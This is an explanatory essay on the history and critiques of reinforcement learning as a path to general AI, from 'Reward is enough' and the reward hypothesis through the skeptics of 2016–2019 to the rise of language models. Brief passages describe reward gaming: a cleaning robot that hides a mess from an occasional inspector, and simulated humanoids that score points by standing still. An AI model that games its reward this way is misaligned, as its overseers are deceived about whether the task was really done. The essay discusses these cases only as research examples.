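The two groups used different tasks, and Kwon and colleagues tested only small and mid-sized models, so stronger models may make better use of rewards. Still, the contrast is large with the meta-RL networks of 2016, whose performance fell to chance without rewards in their input. Their training had required them to use those rewards. Predicting text does not require this, and when developers later train a language model by reinforcement learning, the rewards usually change its weights without appearing in its prompt.

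## The claim that reward is enough

Almost exactly a year after OpenAI presented GPT-3, four DeepMind researchers published the most general argument for reinforcement learning as a route to AGI. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that intelligence and all its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Silver's co-authors were Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. (Song and colleagues later reused the title for their work on rewards in prompts.)

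Researchers had usually given each ability its own objective, such as labeling objects correctly for perception or parsing sentences for language. Silver and his co-authors thought a single objective could account for all these abilities.

### From a squirrel to general intelligence

Suppose a squirrel is rewarded for avoiding hunger. It has to recognize good nuts, handle them, choose hiding places and remember them. It also helps to bluff about where the nuts are, so that nobody steals them. A kitchen robot might be rewarded for cleanliness, as judged by a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen. It has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, follow conversations well enough to predict the next mess, and encourage young children to make less mess.

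Neither the squirrel's memory nor the robot's language is rewarded directly. Silver and his co-authors expected such abilities to develop because they help an agent earn reward, whatever the reward is. Even an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects might learn about tides, persuade people to help it, and eventually start a pebble-collecting company. This is a stronger claim than that a designer could produce almost any behavior by rewarding exactly that behavior, for example with a point for every grammatical sentence.

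The argument has four steps:

1. Rewards can express a wide variety of goals.
2. In an environment as rich as the natural world, maximizing even a simple reward requires perception, memory, social skills and so on.
3. An agent that keeps learning to increase its reward will acquire whatever abilities its environment repeatedly demands.
4. A powerful enough reinforcement-learning agent in a rich enough environment could therefore become generally intelligent.

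"Reward is Enough" used AlphaZero as its main example. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems, while AlphaZero learned all of them from a reward for winning.

"Reward is enough" explained language in the same way, as a kind of action. Understanding a warning prevents harm, telling a dog to fetch an object brings the object closer, and negotiating well can provide food. The paper also contrasted programs that imitate by copying recorded actions with a baby watching its mother. The baby has no record of her muscle movements, so it must work out how her body corresponds to its own, guess what she is trying to do, and learn which behavior not to copy. The paper speculated that an agent would learn all this simply because watching others helps it earn reward.

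"Reward is enough" also suggested that one long life in a single complex world could be enough for general intelligence to develop, because an animal meets many different problems while trying to stay fed. XLand, which DeepMind presented later in 2021, instead offered a huge number of separate tasks.

People discussing the paper often treat three claims as one: that a reward can express any goal, that maximizing reward takes intelligence, and that trial and error can in practice find behavior that maximizes reward. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

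### Can a reward express any goal?

The first claim, Sutton's "reward hypothesis", is older than *Reward is enough*. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward (a single number at each step). The paper treats this as a separate hypothesis, and its own argument requires only that rewards can express many goals.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues, including Singh and Precup, showed that the usual kind of reward, called Markov reward, can't express every goal. A Markov reward depends only on the agent's latest experience, such as its current situation and action. It can't, for example, express the goal of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

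A smaller example shows why. An agent walks through two rooms, leaving each by the left or right door, and both doors lead to the same place. The goal is to turn the same way both times. The designer has four rewards to choose:

| | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | a | b |
| Room 2 | c | d |

The two acceptable routes earn a + c and b + d. The two unacceptable ones earn a + d and b + c. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable routes can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. This is still true if the second reward is discounted. For example, if every left door gives a reward of 1 and every right door gives 0, turning left twice earns 2, but turning right twice earns 0, which is less than the 1 earned by either mixed route.

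The problem disappears if the agent's observation in the second room includes its first turn. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for a matching turn, and the reward is still a single number.

Abel and colleagues also devised an efficient method that finds a suitable reward if one exists. They tested it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The failures therefore extend beyond a few contrived cases, although most random sets don't resemble goals that anyone would have.

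Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They defined a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect gives the probabilities of different histories of observations and actions. They proved that a Markov reward can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
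|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two prospects are comparable, even if they come out equal | Promoting justice and mercy, with no way to compare them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that go in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better | Keeping average energy use below a limit |
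| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Putting safety first and using speed only to break ties |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier event can weaken a later preference by a factor from 0 to 1, but can't reverse it | Turning the same way in both rooms |

The first four conditions are the standard ones for rational choice in economics. If a goal meets them, a single-number reward exists, but it may have to depend on the whole history. The fifth condition removes this need and allows the discount factor to vary from one event to another.

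Independence is the least obvious condition. Suppose a taxi should carry as many passengers as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. A careful plan carries 5 passengers a day and uses 10 units, and a fast plan carries 8 and uses 14. The careful plan is better because the fast one exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the taxi works. The careful plan averages 2.5 passengers and 5 units, and the fast plan averages 4 passengers and 7 units. Both are now within the limit, so the fast plan is better. No reward produces both choices, because the coin toss halves the expected reward of both plans and so can't change which is larger.

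This refutes the reward hypothesis only if such goals are legitimate. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper, points out that accepting the hypothesis means rejecting goals whose values can't be compared or measured on one scale. Sutton is willing to reject them. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he told the psychologist Stephen Hanson that people are good at trading off home life against work, even when the two seem incomparable. He called the single number his "null hypothesis".

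In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argued that agents should receive a separate number for each objective instead of a single reward. Suppose one plan scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. Someone who needs some of both would choose the third plan, but no weighted average ranks it first, because one of the other plans always gets at least 5 and the third always gets 4. This is a good argument against adding up objectives with fixed weights, but it doesn't rule out every single-number reward, since a designer could reward the lower of the two scores at the end.

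Using several numbers does make rewards more expressive. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proved that such rewards can specify any set of acceptable policies, as long as the policies involve no randomness. In the two rooms, one number could be the left turns in room 1 minus those in room 2, and the other could be the negative of that. Turning the same way in both rooms gives 0 and 0, while any other route makes one of the numbers negative, so the acceptable routes are those with no negative total.

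So the reward hypothesis is false for some goals that people might reasonably have. This does little to weaken the argument of *Reward is enough*, which needs only some simple reward that leads to intelligence, and rewards for satisfying hunger or collecting pebbles are easy to express as numbers.

### Does maximizing reward take intelligence?

Sutton defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He told AIhub that anything with a general ability to maximize reward is therefore intelligent, "almost by definition". This definition makes the second claim hard to deny, but it doesn't establish how much intelligence a particular reward requires in a particular world.

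An agent may find an easier way to earn the reward. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) gives the example of a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of removing it, which could work well if a person inspects the kitchen only occasionally. An agent may also settle for much less than the maximum, like the POET walkers that stopped in front of the first serious obstacle. According to slides for a 2025 course at McGill University, the natural world is rich enough for the hypothesis, but most environments in reinforcement-learning research are definitely not.

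Vamplew and colleagues agreed that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and a basic form of language. They doubted that it could explain more complex social behavior, such as persuading someone without losing their trust. They also argued that animals don't rely on a single reward. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours or days, and its body uses several separate signals just to track salt. Dopamine signals the difference between expected and actual reward, much like the error in temporal-difference learning, so it is not the universal reward it may appear to be.

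This is good evidence that animals have many reward signals, but weaker evidence that no single number could summarize them. Food is worth more to a hungry animal, for example, but a single reward could account for that by depending on how hungry the animal is. Vamplew and his co-authors also conceded that an agent with one reward might develop several internal ones, just as evolution produced hunger and pain by selecting for reproduction. They thought it more practical for designers to supply several rewards from the start.

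They had a better argument for doing so. An agent that sees only a total reward can't tell how much of it came from speed and how much from safety. If its user starts to care more about safety, it has to learn again from new rewards, whereas an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adjust almost immediately.

The second claim is also hard to falsify. Hanson described experiments in which animals kept pressing a lever for food even with a bowl of free food behind them. Sutton replied that rewards probably include intrinsic motivation, such as the value of understanding the world. That may be right, but if researchers can assume a new reward to explain each surprising behavior, no behavior can contradict the claim.

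*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) makes this problem more serious. It explains human behavior as pattern completion, in which people do what fits the situation, as a language model continues a text. The theory has no scalar reward, yet it is meant to account for the same data as theories that have one. If both kinds of theory can fit everything people do, being able to describe behavior as maximizing reward doesn't show that reward produced it.

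In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) compared the hypothesis to radical behaviorism, the school of psychology that explained behavior through stimuli and reinforcement, and to economists' picture of people as pure maximizers. *Reward is enough* had already answered the first comparison by arguing that a reinforcement-learning agent can build and use internal states, which behaviorists left out.

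### Can trial and error find it?

The third claim matters most to anyone trying to build AGI, and it had the least support. Silver and his co-authors called it a conjecture. They offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and acknowledged that learning fails in some artificial environments. Sutton told AIhub that reward was enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution".

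Evolution took billions of years, and Clune had already questioned whether laboratories would have enough computing power to copy it, so evolution's success doesn't prove that the approach would work in practice. A person can learn a language in a few years only because evolution has already produced a brain that is good at learning languages.

Silver and his co-authors replied that evolution may explain the brain a baby is born with, while trial and error during its life explains how that brain develops into an adult's. They accepted that some knowledge must be innate, because a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn anything about lions. An artificial agent would get this knowledge from its designers. This is a reasonable account of animals, but it means that trial and error within one lifetime explains only part of their intelligence.

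Alexander (2021), in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, questioned whether evolution is reinforcement learning. Organisms receive no reward for being fit, and the obvious substitute, their number of children, can be misleading. Suppose a mutation increases both fertility and sensitivity to heat. The organism's descendants may multiply for many generations until a heat wave kills them all. The organism dies long before it becomes clear whether the mutation was an advantage, so it cannot learn from the outcome.

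A second objection was that one number per step contains too little information to learn from. "Reward is enough" answered that an agent can also learn from everything it observes. It can predict what will happen next and plan with those predictions, learn a value function that gives feedback before the reward arrives, and watch other agents. MuZero had already shown that some of this works. On this account, reward is enough to define the agent's goal, but the agent learns much of what it knows from other signals.

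Alexander also proposed a test based on the idea that an AGI should be able to design reinforcement-learning agents, since people can. He imagined an environment that gives an agent a random number of keystrokes to write the code for a new agent and a proof that the code is an agent. The reward measures how good the new agent is. Fixing the number of keystrokes stops the first agent from collecting quick rewards by writing very simple programs.

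A suitable measure is hard to find. Legg and Hutter's formula is impossible to compute, and *Reward is enough* doesn't define a "sufficiently powerful" agent. Alexander claimed only that supporters of reinforcement learning had not shown it would pass this test, not that it would fail. Researchers have since automated part of agent design. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that discovered the learning algorithm its agents use. Silver and Singh, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, were on the team.

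### Prediction as a rival

Silver and his co-authors submitted their paper in November 2020, and it cites GPT-3. They credited text prediction with progress on grammar, summarization and dialogue, but they didn't think prediction alone could be enough, because predicting what will happen doesn't tell an agent what to do. They also expected an agent to need language for situations that no collection of text covers, such as controlling a new disease.

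But a network trained on human text also predicts what a person would say or do next, and an agent can act on that prediction. The paper covers this possibility under supervised learning. It grants that enough human data might conceivably produce every ability that people have. It objects that such a system couldn't pursue non-human goals in non-human environments, and might never discover anything beyond what people already do. Records of squirrels collecting nuts, for instance, are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

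The concession mattered more than "Reward is enough" suggested. Language models got most of their breadth from human text, without first learning from rewards in a rich environment. The objection to relying on human data alone did have evidence behind it, since AlphaGo Zero had overtaken a network that imitated human players. But a developer can train a network on text first and use rewards afterwards.

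### The thesis since 2025

This combination has given the thesis new support. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* links the 2021 paper to DeepSeek-R1, which it treats as evidence that a simple reward is enough for learning complex reasoning. R1 developed reasoning skills that nobody had rewarded separately, much as the hypothesis predicts. But it started as a language model that had already learned a great deal, so its success doesn't show that reward could have produced the same abilities from scratch.

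Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, still expect superhuman abilities to come mainly from experience, though they acknowledge the "sweeping level of generality" that human data has given language models. They are also more specific about rewards than in 2021, when almost any reward would do because the question was only whether intelligence would emerge. They now propose that people's goals determine which measurable signals from the world the agent should try to improve. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) supports the general direction but objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain how this would work.

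Others have moved further from the original wording. The McGill slides suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title, which keeps the agent and its goals without insisting on reward. *Agent-centric learning* proposes that agents should focus on organizing their own knowledge instead of maximizing an external reward. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) agrees with Vamplew and colleagues that a single number can't match the complexity of human rewards.

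In a May 2026 talk, the philosopher de Font Reaulx described a conflict between two roles of reward. A reward that drives learning has to be simple enough for an animal to be born with it, like the relief of hunger, but a reward that explains what someone is trying to achieve has to include whatever they value for its own sake. A squirrel's hunger might fill both roles, but it is much harder to find one signal that fills both for a person.

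## What skeptics said between 2016 and 2019

Some of the objections that *Reward is enough* answered in 2021 were several years old, and many had come from deep learning researchers. Doina Precup, one of the paper's four authors, had co-written a well-known study of how unreliable deep reinforcement learning was.

### Too much practice

Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, collected the everyday complaints of people who used the method. He was applying it to robots at Google Brain and wanted more people to work on it. But when someone asked him whether it could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time.

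His first complaint was that the agents needed too much practice. Rainbow, a 2017 successor to DQN, needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, before its median score over 57 Atari games matched the human level. Most people pick up such a game within minutes. Rainbow was still fast for the field, where the previous record was 70 million frames. The 2015 DQN's median score had not reached the human level after 200 million.

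*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) had made the same comparison for a single game, Frostbite, in which the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo. After 924 hours of practice, DQN reached less than 10% of the level that DeepMind's human tester reached after about two. Improved versions reached 83% and 96%, but one was barely better than random play after its first two hours. Two of the researchers watched an expert play on YouTube for two minutes, and both beat the tester's average score within 20 minutes of practice.

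Irpan accepted that none of this matters where experience is easy to generate, as in a game, but he thought most real-world problems were different. Even in games, other methods often did better. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search easily outscored DQN at Atari if it could use the game's emulator to look ahead. The comparison is unfair because DQN didn't look ahead, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants a high score. When Irpan searched for products that relied on deep reinforcement learning, he found two, both at Google. One reduced power use in data centers, and the other designed image-recognition networks.

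### Results that depended on luck

Training could also fail. Irpan's example was one of the easiest tasks in Gym, balancing a pendulum upright. The agent observes three numbers and sets a fourth, the turning force, and its reward rises as the pendulum gets closer to vertical. Irpan ran the same program ten times, changing only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. Seven runs worked and three failed, which researchers in the field considered a success.

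Such failures slowed research. If a supervised network does no better than chance, there is almost certainly a bug. With reinforcement learning, the cause might be a bug, poor settings or bad luck, and a researcher has to run the program many more times to find out. Irpan expected to reproduce one published algorithm in two or three weeks, but it took him six. He quoted an online comment by Karpathy that supervised learning "wants to work" whereas reinforcement learning "must be forced to work".

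*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017), which Precup co-wrote, examined how the choice of random seed could affect published results. The researchers trained a simulated two-legged runner ten times with TRPO, a common policy-gradient method, again changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. A standard statistical test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms.

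*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reported that every deep reinforcement-learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five random seeds or fewer. Ten runs can be split in half in 126 ways, and some splits will show a much larger gap between the halves than others. Researchers sometimes reported only their best runs, which distorts a comparison in the same way as picking one of those uneven splits.

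Scores also depended on the code. With the same network and settings, three published versions of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the runner. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) cites a finding that PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five, outperformed TRPO mostly because of coding details. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later analysis of an Atari benchmark, which found that with five runs per game, a change that did nothing would look like an improvement in about half of all comparisons.

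All this is strong evidence against papers that claimed a modest improvement over an older algorithm, but not against AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the earlier AlphaGo, which was far too large to be luck. Irpan also pointed out that unreliable training may not matter in practice. A finance company, for example, can train three trading agents, test them, and keep the most profitable one.

### Random search

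If coding details and luck explained so much, a much simpler method might do as well. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) tried random search, a method at least 50 years old. Their policy had no hidden layers and computed the force on each joint of a simulated robot as a weighted sum of the robot's current positions and speeds.

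To improve the weights θ, the program picks a random change δ and runs the robot twice, once with a little of the change added and once with the same amount subtracted. It repeats this for N random changes and then updates the weights:

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ [r(θ + νδ) − r(θ − νδ)] δ

Here r is the total reward of a run, ν is the size of the trial changes and α sets the size of the update. If adding the change earns 110 and subtracting it earns 90, the weights move in the direction of δ, and if the results are reversed, they move in the opposite direction. This method doesn't require working out which action earned the reward. Mania and his co-authors added three refinements, including rescaling the inputs and ignoring the least promising changes.

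This table gives the average number of practice runs that each method needed to reach a set score:

| Simulated robot | Random search | TRPO with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 1,973 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah (the two-legged runner) | 1,707 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 24,000 | 14,250 |
| Ant (four legs) | 20,800 | 73,500 |

Random search also needed little computing power. In half of 100 attempts, it taught a simulated humanoid to walk well in 21 minutes or less on one machine with 48 processors, whereas TRPO took about a day. But on HalfCheetah, random search scored 5,024, while a newer method called SAC scored about 11,500 after ten million steps. Mania and colleagues had also picked the best settings for each robot, which inflated their scores.

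Their method also depended on luck. Across 100 random seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most of the robots, but only 20% of the time on Walker2d. Some of the humanoids learned to hop on one leg or walk backwards.

*Exploration in Action Space* (2020) offers an explanation for the success of random search over a policy's weights. In one example, an agent that tries random actions at every step of a long run may be searching through 6,000 dimensions, while random search over the weights has only 17. This advantage disappears when a policy needs millions of weights, for instance to read a screen.

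The results therefore reflect more on the benchmarks than on deep reinforcement learning, since a task that a weighted sum can solve is a poor test of a deep network. The scoring was also poor, because Gym gave the humanoid 5 points for each step it stayed upright. It could score almost 5,000 by standing still for 1,000 steps, and one earlier paper had counted 2,500 as success.

### Learning from nothing

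A reviewer of the Frostbite paper defended DQN's need for so much practice by saying that it was not really doing the same task as a person. A human player has years of experience with objects, games and goals, while DQN starts "completely from scratch". Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, because people never start from scratch and a machine that is supposed to learn like a person shouldn't either.

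"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" also listed new goals that someone could give a Frostbite player: get the lowest possible score, finish each level at the last moment, or beat a friend by only a little so as not to embarrass them. A person can try any of these immediately, but DQN would need retraining because everything it had learned served one goal.

Small changes to a game could defeat an agent. In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, discussed a popular video claiming that DQN "realizes" in Breakout that digging a tunnel through the wall is the best technique. Researchers at the company Vicarious had tested a successor to DQN on altered versions of the game. The agent failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that it had no concept of a wall and had learned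 only what to do in very particular situations.

This was one of ten limits he described, and he thought most of them arose because networks do well near their training examples and badly further away. In the 1990s he had trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. When given 15, they output 14. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the networks had learned to put a 0 there.

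Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford graduate student, objected to learning from scratch in *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw* (The Gradient, 2018). He asked readers to imagine playing their first board game with a friend who tells them which moves are allowed but not how to win. After several weeks and thousands of losses, they just manage to win one game. Nobody would choose to learn this way, he argued, so it was odd to make it an ambition for AI. He called Go perhaps "the hardest easy problem", because it is easy to simulate and score, and players can see the whole board.

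Defenders pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which had become stronger than its predecessors without learning from human games, and so without copying human mistakes. Kurenkov replied that a program could start with human games, continue with self-play, and probably end up just as strong. The AlphaGo Zero experiment couldn't settle this, because it compared self-play with a network trained only to imitate people.

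In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Marcus denied that AlphaZero had started from nothing. DeepMind's programmers had given it the rules, the tree search and a network design suited to patterns on a board. He suspected that the Atari agent, which had none of the game-specific parts, would have failed at Go. Marcus was writing about built-in structure, which AlphaZero had plenty of, while Kurenkov was writing about experience from outside the game being played, which it had none of.

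The skeptics also disagreed with other researchers about where prior knowledge should come from. Marcus wanted developers to build more of it into their systems. At a debate in October 2017, he listed ten candidates, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, thought none of them had to be innate. Lake and his co-authors took no position on whether people are born with such knowledge or learn it. RL² was one attempt to let agents acquire prior knowledge through practice.

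### The cherry on the cake

LeCun objected that an agent can learn little from a reward. "If intelligence is a cake, the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning," he said at the machine-learning conference NIPS in December 2016, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019). He called supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry.

The comparison was about how much information each kind of training provides. In slides from the following month, LeCun (2017) estimated that a reward provides a few bits for some examples, a human label provides 10 to 10,000 bits per example, and predicting raw data provides millions. The result of a game of Go, for example, provides at most one bit, and a player makes dozens of moves to get it. A label chosen from 1,000 options provides about 10 bits. A single uncompressed video frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains over 7 million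 bits, and a network that predicts the next frame can compare its guess with all of them.

Counting bits exaggerates the difference, because many of the bits are useless. A network may use most of its capacity to predict how leaves move in the wind. LeCun called these bits "unreliable bits", and he wrote in the abstract of his NIPS talk, *Predictive Learning*, that the main difficulty is that the world is only partly predictable. He also wrote on a slide that the cake was "not a jab at RL", which his laboratory used. He expected agents to learn a model of the world by prediction and then use it for planning and reinforcement learning.

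Researchers in reinforcement learning looked for ways to help agents learn more from each attempt, which Irpan described as adding more cherries to the cake. One method, hindsight experience replay, treats a failed attempt as a success at something else. If a robot arm misses its target, the program relabels the place the arm reached as the target, and the agent learns how to get there. AlphaGo Zero had also partly got around the problem of learning little from each attempt, since its search produced a training example for every move.

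By 2019, LeCun (2019) was calling the bulk of the cake "self-supervised" learning, the term that language-model developers also use.

### Skill that practice can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the Google researcher François Chollet objected to the way laboratories measured progress. He argued that developers can get a system to any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice, so a high score is weak evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills.

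Chollet illustrated this with a program that stores situations from a video game along with a good action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. With enough examples it could play any video game well, but it would be useless for everything else. He thought deep networks worked in much the same way.

People naturally treat skill at chess as a sign of intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and a good player must have learned it with abilities that also work elsewhere. A program may become skilled without such general abilities. Chollet called OpenAI Five very brittle despite all its practice, because ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days, though only a few teams managed this.

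OpenAI had presented the agent as a step toward systems that could handle the complexity of the real world. The better defense was that laboratories used games to test learning algorithms that they could then apply elsewhere. Chollet answered that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet found a use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games.

François Chollet proposed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only basic ideas such as objects and counting. The hidden test tasks differ from the public ones, so practice should help less than it does in a game.

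### How the objections held up

The objections to learning from reward alone have held up well. Agents that started from nothing never became efficient: even AdA needed centuries of simulated practice before it could learn new XLand tasks at human speed. Objections to neural networks in general have done much worse. Several of the skeptics' remedies also came true:

| Remedy | Proposed by | What happened |
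|---|---|---|
| Use reinforcement learning only to fine-tune a network that has already learned another way | Irpan | Became the usual way to train language models |
| Learn the reward from human ratings | Irpan | Helped turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT |
| Learn mostly by predicting raw data | LeCun | Worked first and best with text, though his slides featured video |
| Give the agent instructions and prior experience | The Gradient | Language models get both, mostly from text |
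| Combine networks with symbolic programs | Marcus | Happened in part, since language models can write and run code |

Irpan deserves only some of the credit for the first two. He listed nine plausible futures, including faster hardware and better models of the environment, and did not say which he thought most likely. The fine-tuning idea came from the original AlphaGo, which had imitated people before it played against itself. But he had identified the right problem, which is that reinforcement learning has to find its first success by chance unless the network already produces sensible behavior.

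Irpan wrote that deep reinforcement learning was among the closest things to general AI. He never argued that general AI was far away, and in 2020 he moved his own AGI forecast earlier. Kurenkov also made a narrower claim, that AlphaGo's success alone was no reason to expect AGI soon. He was correct, even though general systems then arrived by another route sooner than many skeptics expected.

Marcus went further, and thought that deep learning as a whole might be "approaching a wall" and that general AI would require different kinds of solutions. He doubted that unsupervised learning would help much with open-ended reasoning. As far as he knew, nobody had tried deep learning on questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Language models now answer these easily, and they learned to do so largely by predicting text. Marcus was right that agents needed more prior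 knowledge, but LeCun was closer to the truth in thinking that a network could learn it.

Chollet's objection is the hardest to judge. He was right that beating champions at a video game is weak evidence of general intelligence. But language models also get their skill from training, on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and this text covers so many subjects that the models are useful almost everywhere. He had not expected more data to bring broad abilities closer, though he acknowledged that later forms of deep learning might generalize better.

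ARC is now in its third edition, each harder than the last. *Continual-ARC* (2026) reports that a significant gap remains on the current edition between what people solve in a minute and what models solve from the same examples. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that such a test measures skill at one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet had made a similar point about Dota and Go.

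## How language models overtook the plan

LeCun's cake analogy was about how much a machine can learn from each example. The idea required plentiful raw data that networks could learn to predict, and text turned out to be the best candidate. Between 2017 and 2023, first OpenAI and then DeepMind moved their main effort from simulated worlds to text.

### The information in a game and in a web page

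How much an agent learns from winning or losing depends on how predictable the result was. If it wins with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. An evenly matched game gives 1 bit, which is the maximum. At one win in a thousand games, the average drops to about 0.011 bits. In a task that requires thirty correct choices in a row, where random play succeeds about once in a billion attempts, an agent needs some 32 million attempts to collect a single bit.

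*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of 20.3 million web pages containing 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1,130 tokens per page, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An untrained network that assigns every token equal probability has a prediction loss of log₂ 50,257 = 15.6 bits per token, or about 17,600 bits per page. By the paper's formula, training a model with 1.5 billion parameters reduces the loss to about 3.3 bits per token, or about 3,750 bits per page.

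AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, so the results gave it at most 4.9 million bits of information, about as much as 1,300 ordinary web pages contain. Dota results provide even less information per decision. Each game involves about 20,000 decisions but has only one result, which gives at most 0.00005 bits per decision, compared with 3.3 bits per token of text.

Like LeCun's estimates, these figures overstate the gap, because many of the bits in a web page are useless and both game agents learned from more than the final result. John Schulman, who co-led reinforcement learning at OpenAI, said on the podcast Manifold in 2019 that predicting everything probably wastes some of a network's capacity on irrelevant details, but that a big enough network can absorb the useful information as well.

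Text is also faster to process. A transformer can check its predictions for a whole stretch of existing text at once, whereas an agent has to play a game step by step before it learns the result. A language model trained with reinforcement learning also has to write its answer step by step before it gets a reward. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that a model may have to generate hundreds of thousands of tokens to earn a single reward. For models that reason at length, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training yields less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens generated.

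### Exploration that people have already done

Those bits also contain information about how people pursue goals. Suppose someone asks an online forum how to stop a tap from dripping. The question states a goal, and the first reply gives a plan: turn off the water, unscrew the handle, replace the washer. A later post reports that the new washer was the wrong size. To predict this thread well, a network has to learn which steps serve which goal and what tends to go wrong. An agent starting from nothing would have to learn all this by trial and error in a plumbing simulator, if one existed.

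The 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes the order in which a network might learn from text. A network that guesses characters at random has a prediction loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to between 3 and 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. After that, even mistakes that any reader would notice add little to the loss. Always getting "he" and "she" right in a sentence about someone called Janelle, rather than guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

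People can predict text with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character. The essay argues that for a model to close the last part of the gap with people, it needs much of what we call understanding, such as knowing that ice cream in a freezer will freeze, not melt.

This argument shows what knowledge perfect prediction would require, but not that training would ever achieve it. *The Scaling Hypothesis* raises this objection itself. Cases that require reasoning might be so rare that a network would need more text than exists to learn from them, or the network might keep memorizing facts without learning to reason. Only experiments could settle this, and OpenAI had started running them while it was focused mostly on games.

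### From product reviews to GPT-3

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, April 2017) described a recurrent network trained to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon reviews. Training took a month on four GPUs. Although the network was trained without sentiment labels, one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favorable. On film reviews from another website, that unit alone separated positive from negative reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at a positive value, the network generated glowing reviews, and when they held it at a negative value, it generated complaints.

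The network probably learned to track sentiment because doing so helps with prediction, since a third angry sentence is likely after two. But it had learned mainly about products. It did poorly at judging whether two descriptions of images meant the same thing, and it soon stopped improving on reviews of local businesses, however many labeled examples it got. Radford and colleagues recommended larger models and more varied text. Sutskever, one of the three researchers, was evidently also pursuing self-play, which he called a key path to AGI in an email two months later.

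OpenAI followed this advice over the next three years:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review network | 2017 | About 80 million | 38 GB of Amazon reviews |
| GPT | 2018 | About 100 million | Several thousand books |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web pages |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 570 GB of filtered web pages, plus books and Wikipedia |

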